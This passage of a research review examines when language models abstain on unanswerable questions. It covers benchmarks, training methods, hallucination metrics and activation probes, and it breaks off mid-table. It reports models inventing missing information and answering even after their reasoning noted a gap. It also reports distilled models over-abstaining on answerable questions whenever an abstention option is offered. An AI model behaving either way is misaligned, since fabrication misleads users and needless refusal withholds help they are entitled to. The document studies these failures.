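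| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

Abstention rates for Phi-4, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B rose by at most 3.4 points, even though they had plenty of room to rise. One could object that abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5 and had little room to rise, but that doesn't explain the small increases in these three models.

Rewording the prompt changed the abstention rate more than changing the threshold did. Without the "I abstain" line, two paraphrases of the same rule at t = 0.75 led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A prompt that permitted abstention but gave no threshold led to 55% abstention. A prompt that asked for a short reply led to 9%, so brevity doesn't explain why the "I abstain" line raised abstention.

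The models' individual decisions are further evidence that they weren't applying the threshold. A model that answers a question when it needs to be 90% sure should also answer it when it needs to be only 50% sure. Moon compared decisions across five thresholds and found that the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, with one checkpoint breaking it on 40%. The experiment couldn't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed how confident the models were.

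The models had some usable information about their own accuracy. Moon made each checkpoint answer every question and then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon then adjusted the resulting probabilities to match actual accuracy and applied the threshold outside the model.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Accuracy when answering | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy when answering |
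|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the outside threshold, coverage fell as t rose. With the "I abstain" line, it stayed almost the same.

At a threshold of 0.5, the models were 82% accurate with the "I abstain" line but answered only 7% of the questions, while accuracy with the outside method was 71%. When Moon set the outside method to answer the same number of questions, its accuracy was 2.0 to 3.8 points higher than with the line, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The two methods therefore seem to have chosen which questions to answer about equally well and to have differed mainly in how many they answered.

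An outside threshold needs probabilities that have been adjusted on suitable data. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with t at 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, using prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which wasn't used in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to 93% or more. Someone who tested only the prompt without that instruction would have concluded that training had made the model very cautious.

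### Models that take any abstention option they are offered

The same uncertainty affects multiple-choice tests that offer an option such as "unknown". Rath studied this in distilled models, which are small "student" models trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The main test was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of its questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". The stereotyped answer is the tempting mistake on these questions, much like the plausible answer in SQuAD 2.0.

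Rath first ran untrained students (the models before distillation) more than once with different random sampling. Some of them gave a stereotyped answer to between 10% and 27% of the questions they had answered "unknown" in another run. For two steadier models, the figure was under 1%. Someone comparing a model's answers before and after training, question by question, could mistake these random changes for damage done by the training.

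The obvious way to make a student model abstain is to train it on examples of abstention. Rath mixed such examples into the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B. The trained students chose "unknown" on nearly every BBQ question where it was correct, but they also rarely answered questions whose answer was in the text.

Rath then gave the students 2,376 school science questions, first with four possible answers and then with "Cannot be determined" as a fifth option. The fifth option was never correct.

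| Training | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with the fifth option added | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary examples only | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| 1% abstention examples | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 2% abstention examples | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| 5% abstention examples | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| 7% abstention examples | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |

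Most of these students could still answer the science questions as well as the original model, but they had learned to choose an abstention option whenever one was offered. On a test of only unanswerable questions, the student trained with 7% abstention examples could look like the best model in the table.

Extra abstention can also make a model seem less biased. Rath looked at BBQ questions where the text gives the answer and the answer contradicts the stereotype. A student trained on the outputs of Gemma 2 9B chose the stereotype on about 20 percentage points fewer of these questions than the original model. But it answered only 60% of them, compared with 99% for the original. Among the questions each model answered, the improvement was less than 5 points. The student's overall accuracy was also a third lower than the original's.

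The arithmetic is the same as for the plausible-answer score. The original model chose the stereotype in about 44% of its answers. If it had answered 60% of the questions instead of 99%, and still chosen the stereotype in 44% of its answers, the rate over all questions would have fallen from about 44% to 26%. Abstention alone could therefore account for about 17 of the 20 points. Comparing only the answered questions is also imperfect, because the two models answered different sets of questions. Rath therefore reports the share of questions answered as well.

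A rise in abstention is therefore as ambiguous as a rise in plausible answers. Higher abstention recall or fewer plausible answers might come from better reading, a higher threshold for answering, a line in the prompt or a tendency to choose the abstention option. To tell these causes apart, researchers also need to test the model on answerable questions in the same format, with the same invitation to abstain.

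In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should act on one and abstain on the other, and give credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores 0%. One that acts at random with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. Agents that are equally good at telling the two kinds of task apart can still score differently if their thresholds for acting differ, so a pair score doesn't replace a comparison at matched coverage.

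### Which results might not apply to frontier models

Moon tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Rath tested students with 135 million to 3.8 billion. Frontier models are much more capable, and abstention behavior seems to change with size. On a harder set of science questions, the untrained SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters chose an incorrect abstention option 93% of the time, while the version with 1.7 billion parameters did so 7% of the time. A very high rate in a tiny model may therefore reflect difficulty with the question format.

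Larger models may also respond more to a stated threshold. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold t rose. On a related set of questions, none of the four fully trained models in Moon's main experiment abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. In another test, Moon told models how likely an answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded clearly to the threshold there, although it barely affected whether they answered questions themselves. The change of −0.8 points therefore does not reliably predict what a frontier model would do.

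Instructions also affect how often larger models abstain. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstention from 63.2% to 1.5%. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure to answer. Kalai and colleagues didn't test the stated number separately from the invitation to abstain, so their results can't show how much of the frontier models' abstention came from each.

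## Comparisons across models and training stages

A model that answers more questions correctly than another model, or than its own earlier training stage, does not reliably abstain on more of the unanswerable ones. The broadest evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested 20 models on AbstentionBench in 2025. Later studies trained models on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and their results suggest that part of the gap between accuracy and abstention comes from a change in how readily models answer.

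### How AbstentionBench works

Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more. The collection has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and covers six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated answers, matters of opinion, unclear intentions and missing context. In one example of missing context, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying how much the dog weighs.

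The three new datasets come from GSM8K (school math), MMLU (only its high school and college math) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The unanswerable version of each problem omits everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 of them. How many rolls are left?" becomes "How many rolls are left?"

Each question appears in both versions, so its wording can't reveal the label, but the missing context is easy to notice. A model could do well by abstaining on any math question without numbers, so high abstention recall on these sets is only weak evidence of careful reading. A model that invents a number of rolls, however, has clearly made an error.

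The automatic grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 88% of its hand-labeled sample. All the responses in that sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models (models trained to write out long chains of steps before answering). The grader's accuracy could be different on reasoning models' answers.

### Scale and accuracy

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Average abstention recall was almost the same for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall.

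Recall varied far more between datasets. It was nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. The near-zero result may reflect flaws in MediQ more than the models' performance, since a later audit found that many labels in AbstentionBench's medical questions were doubtful.

The relationship between accuracy and abstention also depended on the dataset. More accurate models abstained less on FreshQA, where the unanswerable questions are those whose answers have changed since training, perhaps because they were more likely to have learned the outdated answer. They abstained more on GSM8K-Abstain, the school math set with deleted context. Working out what a problem requires may help a model detect that something is missing.

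That positive correlation is across different models, some of them weak at both tasks, so it doesn't show that making one model more accurate will make it abstain more often. Comparing a model before and after training is a better test of that.

### What each training stage changed

Tülu 3 is a series of open models with a published checkpoint for each training stage. The first stage trains the model on example responses, and the second on pairs of better and worse responses. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the checkpoints with the Llama 3.1 base model, which was trained only to predict text, and found that both stages tended to raise answer accuracy and abstention recall.

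The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention recall fell sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of this kind. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered abstention recall. This stage gives credit for answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was compared with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also fell on math and science questions, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

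Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) had a similar effect. Accuracy improved, while abstention recall stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on another set of unanswerable math problems. DeepSeek's model showed the same pattern, but changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

A system prompt describing situations that call for abstention raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that are correct). Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem, but the gain in recall shows that the models could abstain in some of the cases where they had failed to.

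Most of these models are now out of date, but the difference between reasoning and ordinary models also appears in newer ones. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared pairs from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reasoning models did worse. Every model's prompt included a note that information might be missing.

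People recruited online were also given 24 of the questions. The 83 who passed an attention check took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and every reasoning model abstained less reliably than they did. In the models' written reasoning on unanswerable questions, the first mention of missing information came within roughly the first quarter, but the reasoning continued after that.

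### Lost ability or a lower threshold

Reasoning training may have made models more likely to answer without making them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high, but they found that F1, which here combines precision and recall for abstentions rather than for words, fell too.

But F1 can also fall when only the answering threshold changes. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and abstains on 10% of the answerable ones and 60% of the unanswerable ones. Its abstention precision is 86% and its F1 is 0.71. If its answering threshold is lowered until it abstains on 45% of the unanswerable questions, then by the bell-curve formulas from signal detection it would abstain on about 5% of the answerable ones. Precision rises to 90% but F1 falls to 0.60,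 although the model is just as able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, on two sets of questions. Abstain-Test has about 2,900 questions, mostly from datasets in AbstentionBench, and Abstain-QA is multiple choice. The last column of the table below gives the sensitivity d′, calculated from the two abstention rates.

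| Test | Model | Answer accuracy | Over-abstention | Abstention recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 1.44 |
| Abstain-Test | DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 1.43 |
| Abstain-QA | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 1.23 |
| Abstain-QA | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 1.54 |

On both tests, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, was more accurate and abstained on fewer unanswerable questions, as AbstentionBench would suggest, but it also abstained on fewer answerable ones. Its d′ was about the same as the other model's on Abstain-Test and higher on Abstain-QA, although an over-abstention rate as low as 0.2% makes the Abstain-QA figure unreliable. There is no sign that DeepSeek-R1 was worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question. This is only one pair of models, so reasoning training could still have reduced discrimination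 in others.

### Training on both kinds of question

If models abstain less because training rewards only correct answers, adding unanswerable questions to the training should make them abstain more. Liang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 3B, a small chat model. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

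On an answerable question, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing added 0.7. The table compares the resulting model, Abstain-R1, with the original model and two variants.

| Version | Answer accuracy | Over-abstention | Abstention recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.43 |
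| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.87 |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.28 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.30 |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. After training, its abstention recall rose by 58.7 points and its over-abstention by only 1.6 points, so a higher threshold for answering can't explain the improvement.

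The variant trained without unanswerable questions had the highest answer accuracy and the lowest abstention recall, so someone choosing between the versions by accuracy alone would pick the one that almost never abstains. The full training also led to a smaller gain in answer accuracy: Abstain-R1 gained 8.4 points over the original model, while this variant gained 18.7. Over-abstention could explain the whole difference if Abstain-R1 could have solved about half of the answerable questions it declined.

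The −1 penalty seems to have mainly changed the threshold. Without the penalty, the model abstained much more on both kinds of question, but d′ was nearly the same.

Abstain-R1 also had higher abstention recall than DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model (68.1% against 58.4%). But it over-abstained almost twice as often, and its d′ was slightly lower. On this test, targeted training brought a small model close to a large one in discrimination, and the small model's higher recall came from abstaining more often.

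The explanations are better evidence of understanding, because a model can't correctly identify what is missing from a question just by abstaining more often. When Abstain-R1 abstained on an unanswerable question, it correctly identified what was missing 80.9% of the time, according to a separate grading model, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to stop models from reasoning past the point where they notice a gap. Their method, SURE, uses the reward

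r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A correct abstention after 40 sentences, with the gap first mentioned in sentence 10, earns 0.625. Stopping at sentence 10 earns 1.

One paper reports results for four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained using about 60% unanswerable questions. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 points in its results, though its abstract gives 14.7%. Answer accuracy fell by 3 points, and reasoning became 44% shorter.

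Two comparison methods help explain the gain. Rewarding accuracy alone, on the same mix of questions, also raised abstention recall, but it lowered answer accuracy by 2 points and barely shortened reasoning on unanswerable questions, from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. Adding a simple length penalty cut that reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered answer accuracy by 9 points.

Models can therefore learn to abstain more while reasoning almost as much as before. The results with longer token limits in AbstentionBench may have depended on how the models had learned to use the extra reasoning. The mix of training questions, with credit for abstaining, could explain much of the gain under all three rewards.

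### Learning when to give up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used only answerable problems in its math training. Models could reply "I don't know", which received a lower reward than a correct answer but a higher reward than a wrong one.

Maximizing the average reward, the obvious approach, sometimes failed completely. One small model ended up abstaining on every training problem. A model that nearly always abstains attempts so few problems that training provides almost no signal for changing its behavior.

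The proposed method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) × log(chance of a correct answer) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

where c sets how much caution matters. The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so the model keeps a strong incentive to solve problems. With c at 0.4, the same small model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

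Researchers trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own line in the prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model told to be very optimistic gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems from AIME, a difficult school math competition. When told to avoid guessing, it gave wrong answers to 8.9%, and its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It therefore abstained on an additional 73% or so of the problems, but lost a correct answer on only about one in 24 of those. This is good evidence that it could distinguish the problems it was likely to get wrong.

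The evidence on unanswerable questions is weaker. On AbstentionBench, the same trained model had an average abstention F1 of 0.472 with a fairly optimistic prompt and 0.677 with the most cautious one, so the difference reflects the prompt. An ordinary Qwen3 chat model of the same size scored 0.590. A program that abstained on every question would have an F1 of 0.62, because 44.7% of the questions in the whole sample were unanswerable. That figure isn't directly comparable if the published scores are averages over datasets, but it shows that a higher F1 can come from abstaining more.

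Rewarding caution can increase success. In Minesweeper, a model's fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the puzzle. Giving credit for this during training raised the share of puzzles solved from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share that ended on a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. The study suggests that playing safe kept the board winnable.

### Adding a search tool

Search tools can also raise accuracy without changing the model. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, and its answerable counterpart specifies the country.

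| Average over nine models | Without search | With search | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% | +13.3 | +24.0% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% | −7.0 | −12.8% |

The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative changes. The loss depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, the average abstention rate fell by only about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while answer accuracy rose by 12.6 points. Seven of those eight abstained less with search, and one slightly more.

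A list of examples in the prompt had a larger effect than search did. In six of the models with search, the list raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered answer accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%. GPT-4o-mini also abstained less on the same final question when it followed a series of answerable questions, but its abstention stayed about the same or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. These effects look more like changes in readiness to answer than in ability.

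Search results may also affect how often models abstain. Models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Xie and colleagues didn't assign the documents at random, so some of this difference may come from the questions. Questions for which all the relevant documents indicate that there is no answer may be obviously unanswerable.

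They also conclude that more reasoning makes the problem worse, but the evidence is thin. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions out of 594.

### Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience

Much of the published evidence on the newest models concerns questions that have answers the model may not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 such questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models have no search tool and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

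The benchmark reports three main numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The third is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A more accurate model can therefore have a higher rate even if it gives fewer wrong answers, as with these two hypothetical models tested on 100 questions.

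| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| K | 60 | 24 | 16 | 36 | 60% |

Model K gives six fewer wrong answers than Model J, but its rate of wrong answers is higher because only 40 questions remain in its denominator, compared with 60 for J. Those 40 may also be harder for K to recognize as beyond its knowledge.

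Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model's hallucination rate was much higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%, but wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. That increase matched the gain in accuracy, so the net scores were level. Even if wrong answers had stayed at 22.0%, the hallucination rate would have risen to about 67%, because it is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

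Changes in abstention can also have a large effect on the net score when accuracy barely moves. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. Gemini 3 Pro's net score at launch was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33, seven points below the figure Artificial Analysis (2026) gave for Fable 5. Wrong answers must have fallen from roughly 40% of questions to about 22%.

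The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of questions. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%, though rounding could shift this by several points. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, has the third lowest, at 8%. Among models with downloadable weights, accuracy rises strongly with size, so such a small model probably gets its low rate by abstaining on most questions.

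Scores from the two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. The hallucination rate is less sensitive to this change, because removing a question that a model got right doesn't affect it. If Model K lost 20 of its 60 correct answers this way, its accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% and its net score from 36 to 20, but its hallucination rate would still be 60%.

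## Tests of whether models can tell that a question is unanswerable

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect that the answer was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Both failures count the same in a benchmark score, but a better prompt or a little training might fix only the second. To tell them apart, researchers examine the numbers that a model computes before and during its response.

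### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those lists. Researchers run the model on some hundreds of questions labeled answerable or unanswerable, record the activations at a chosen point, such as just before the response begins, and fit a formula like

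p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

If a probe accurately separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the model's activations contain some information that correlates with those labels. That information may reflect how the questions are worded rather than whether they can be answered. The model might also never use it when responding.

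### The first evidence

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained probes on three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each of three datasets. They also compared an ordinary prompt with one that included a hint about what to do if a question had no answer. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions with the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2. The last column is the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

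| Dataset | Responses, ordinary prompt | Responses, prompt with hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57.4 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the probe on the model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than the model's responses did. With the hint, the responses did as well as the probe, so the model could use the information once it had been offered a way to abstain. The hint also lowered exact match on answerable questions by about 7% on average across the models and datasets. The equally striking result on Natural Questions is much weaker evidence, because the probe beat a fixed guess by less than six points.

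For comparison, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on each model's first layer, and these all scored below 50. That layer represents a single token without the text around it, so the low scores don't rule out that the main probes relied on the wording of the questions. Wording is probably not the main explanation for the main probes' results on SQuAD 2.0, since a classifier that saw only the questions was right just 63% of the time in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*.

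They also checked whether Flan-UL2 used this information. They altered its activations on SQuAD 2.0 so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, measured on the model's own responses, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the change did some other damage. But the loss in detection was larger, which suggests that the information affected the model's behavior.

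### Reasoning models that register the gap

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on between 16.9% and 54.2% of the 284 unsolvable problems in the test set.

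In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, invented an answer to 27.8% of the problems and kept reasoning until it reached the token limit on another 55.3%. An abstention rate counts both as the same failure.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognized that a question was unanswerable by interrupting their reasoning at various points and asking for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it could correctly abstain at one of those points. The models could often explain what was wrong with the question too, but the prompt had revealed that it was unanswerable by asking why.

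They then trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, recording activations at 1,000 random tokens in the reasoning on each problem. The probe's prediction was the average over all tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was above 80% by the end for most models. By then a model may have written that a condition was missing, so the probe could be picking up something already visible in the text. That would still suggest that the model had detected the missing condition, but not that its activations held information absent from the text.

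When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, Liu and colleagues inserted a warning into the model's reasoning, with an instruction to stop and abstain if anything was missing. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The method didn't help in a later test by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who applied it to Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a prompt that already told the model to stop when it found missing information. Abstention accuracy was 79.4% without the probe and 79.2% with it, and the version with the probe abstained on a third of the answerable questions. A probe may add little when the prompt is already good.

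Researchers can also look for signs of detection in a model's written reasoning, without a probe. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to judge whether the reasoning indicated that information was missing. The rows below are derived from their detection and abstention rates.

| Response to a question with missing information | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
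|---|---|---|
| Reasoning never recognized the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning recognized the gap, but the model didn't abstain | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Model abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |

Both kinds of failure are common, but failure to detect is more common, accounting for about two-thirds of the DeepSeek model's failures and 60% of the Qwen model's. These shares may be too high, because a model could detect a gap without writing it down.

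Gu and colleagues then trained the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The share of cases in which a model mentioned a gap but did not act on it (the middle row) fell to 0.5% or less for both models. The Qwen model still failed to recognize the gap in 27.1% of cases. The training also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model.

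### Confidence in an answer is a different signal

Many systems abstain when they have low confidence in their answer. This works for unanswerable questions only if models are less confident about them, and Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that they mostly aren't. Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters up to 300 questions each from the SelfAware dataset. Half of the sampled questions had no definite answer, for instance because they were philosophical or subjective. Wagner then sorted each model's questions into three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable.

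Wagner measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. To make the comparison fair, Wagner trained the same simple type of classifier on the confidence measures and on the activations. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Groups to separate | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
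| Confidence | Correct and wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence | Answerable and unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations | Correct and wrong answers | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations | Answerable and unanswerable | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones that they got wrong. The answerability probe instead scored wrongly answered questions close to correctly answered ones and far from unanswerable ones. The wrongly and correctly answered questions had both been labeled "answerable" in training. When Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training, the probe still separated them from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, so the separation did not depend on giving them that label.

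*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* had found a similar split in 2020 without looking inside the model. The researchers wanted a BERT system to abstain when its answer was likely to be wrong. They tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, all of which had answers. A second classifier estimated the chance of an error from the lengths of the passage and the answer and the system's five highest probabilities. The researchers scored performance by the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

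The system scored 18.47 with a BERT model trained only on answerable questions and 18.38 with one trained on SQuAD 2.0 (lower is better). A perfect ranking of the first model's answers would have scored 9.64, so training on unanswerable questions closed about 1% of the gap. Low confidence also did poorly at picking out SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Exact match reached 54.0, about five points above the 48.9 for always giving the more common response.

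This result is for one small model from 2020, but Wagner's results are consistent with it. Higher abstention recall on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore poor evidence that a model will withhold wrong answers to answerable questions.

### How much of the signal is wording

Wagner's near-perfect probe scores should be discounted heavily. A classifier that only counted the words in each question, without a language model, separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. The two groups come from different sources and differ in vocabulary, so a probe could get most of the way to 0.98 by detecting the type of question.

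A fairer test used *CREPE*, whose questions all come from the same online forum. Wagner sampled 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions.

| Signal | AUROC on *CREPE*, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe based on the difference between the two groups' average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

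Word counts were now only slightly better than chance, and the probes' AUROC fell to between about 0.7 and 0.8. The probes still beat every other signal, so the activations seem to carry some information about false premises beyond the wording. But given one sound question and one with a false premise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 rates the false-premise question as sounder 30% of the time.

Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on is another way to check for dataset quirks. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this with SQuAD 2.0 and three other reading datasets. For Llama 3 8B, a trained probe recognized 97.7% of the unanswerable questions in RepLiQA, the dataset it was trained on, but only 36.6% of those in SQuAD 2.0. A probe based on the difference between average activations recognized 72.5% of the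 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, or 81.5% after Lavi and colleagues adjusted its threshold on examples from that dataset.

Some of what the probes detect therefore carries over between datasets of this kind, although the best cut-off differs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports good transfer between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but does not settle how far different reasons have separate signals. Lavi and colleagues' probes did much worse on *CREPE*, with an F1 of about 60 even after adjustment.

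### Telling a model to check the premise

An instruction might bring out any information a model has about false premises, as the hint did on SQuAD 2.0. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from *CREPE* by telling the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Another version gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most likely to contain a false premise, and a control gave it for a random 35%.

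| When the model received the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
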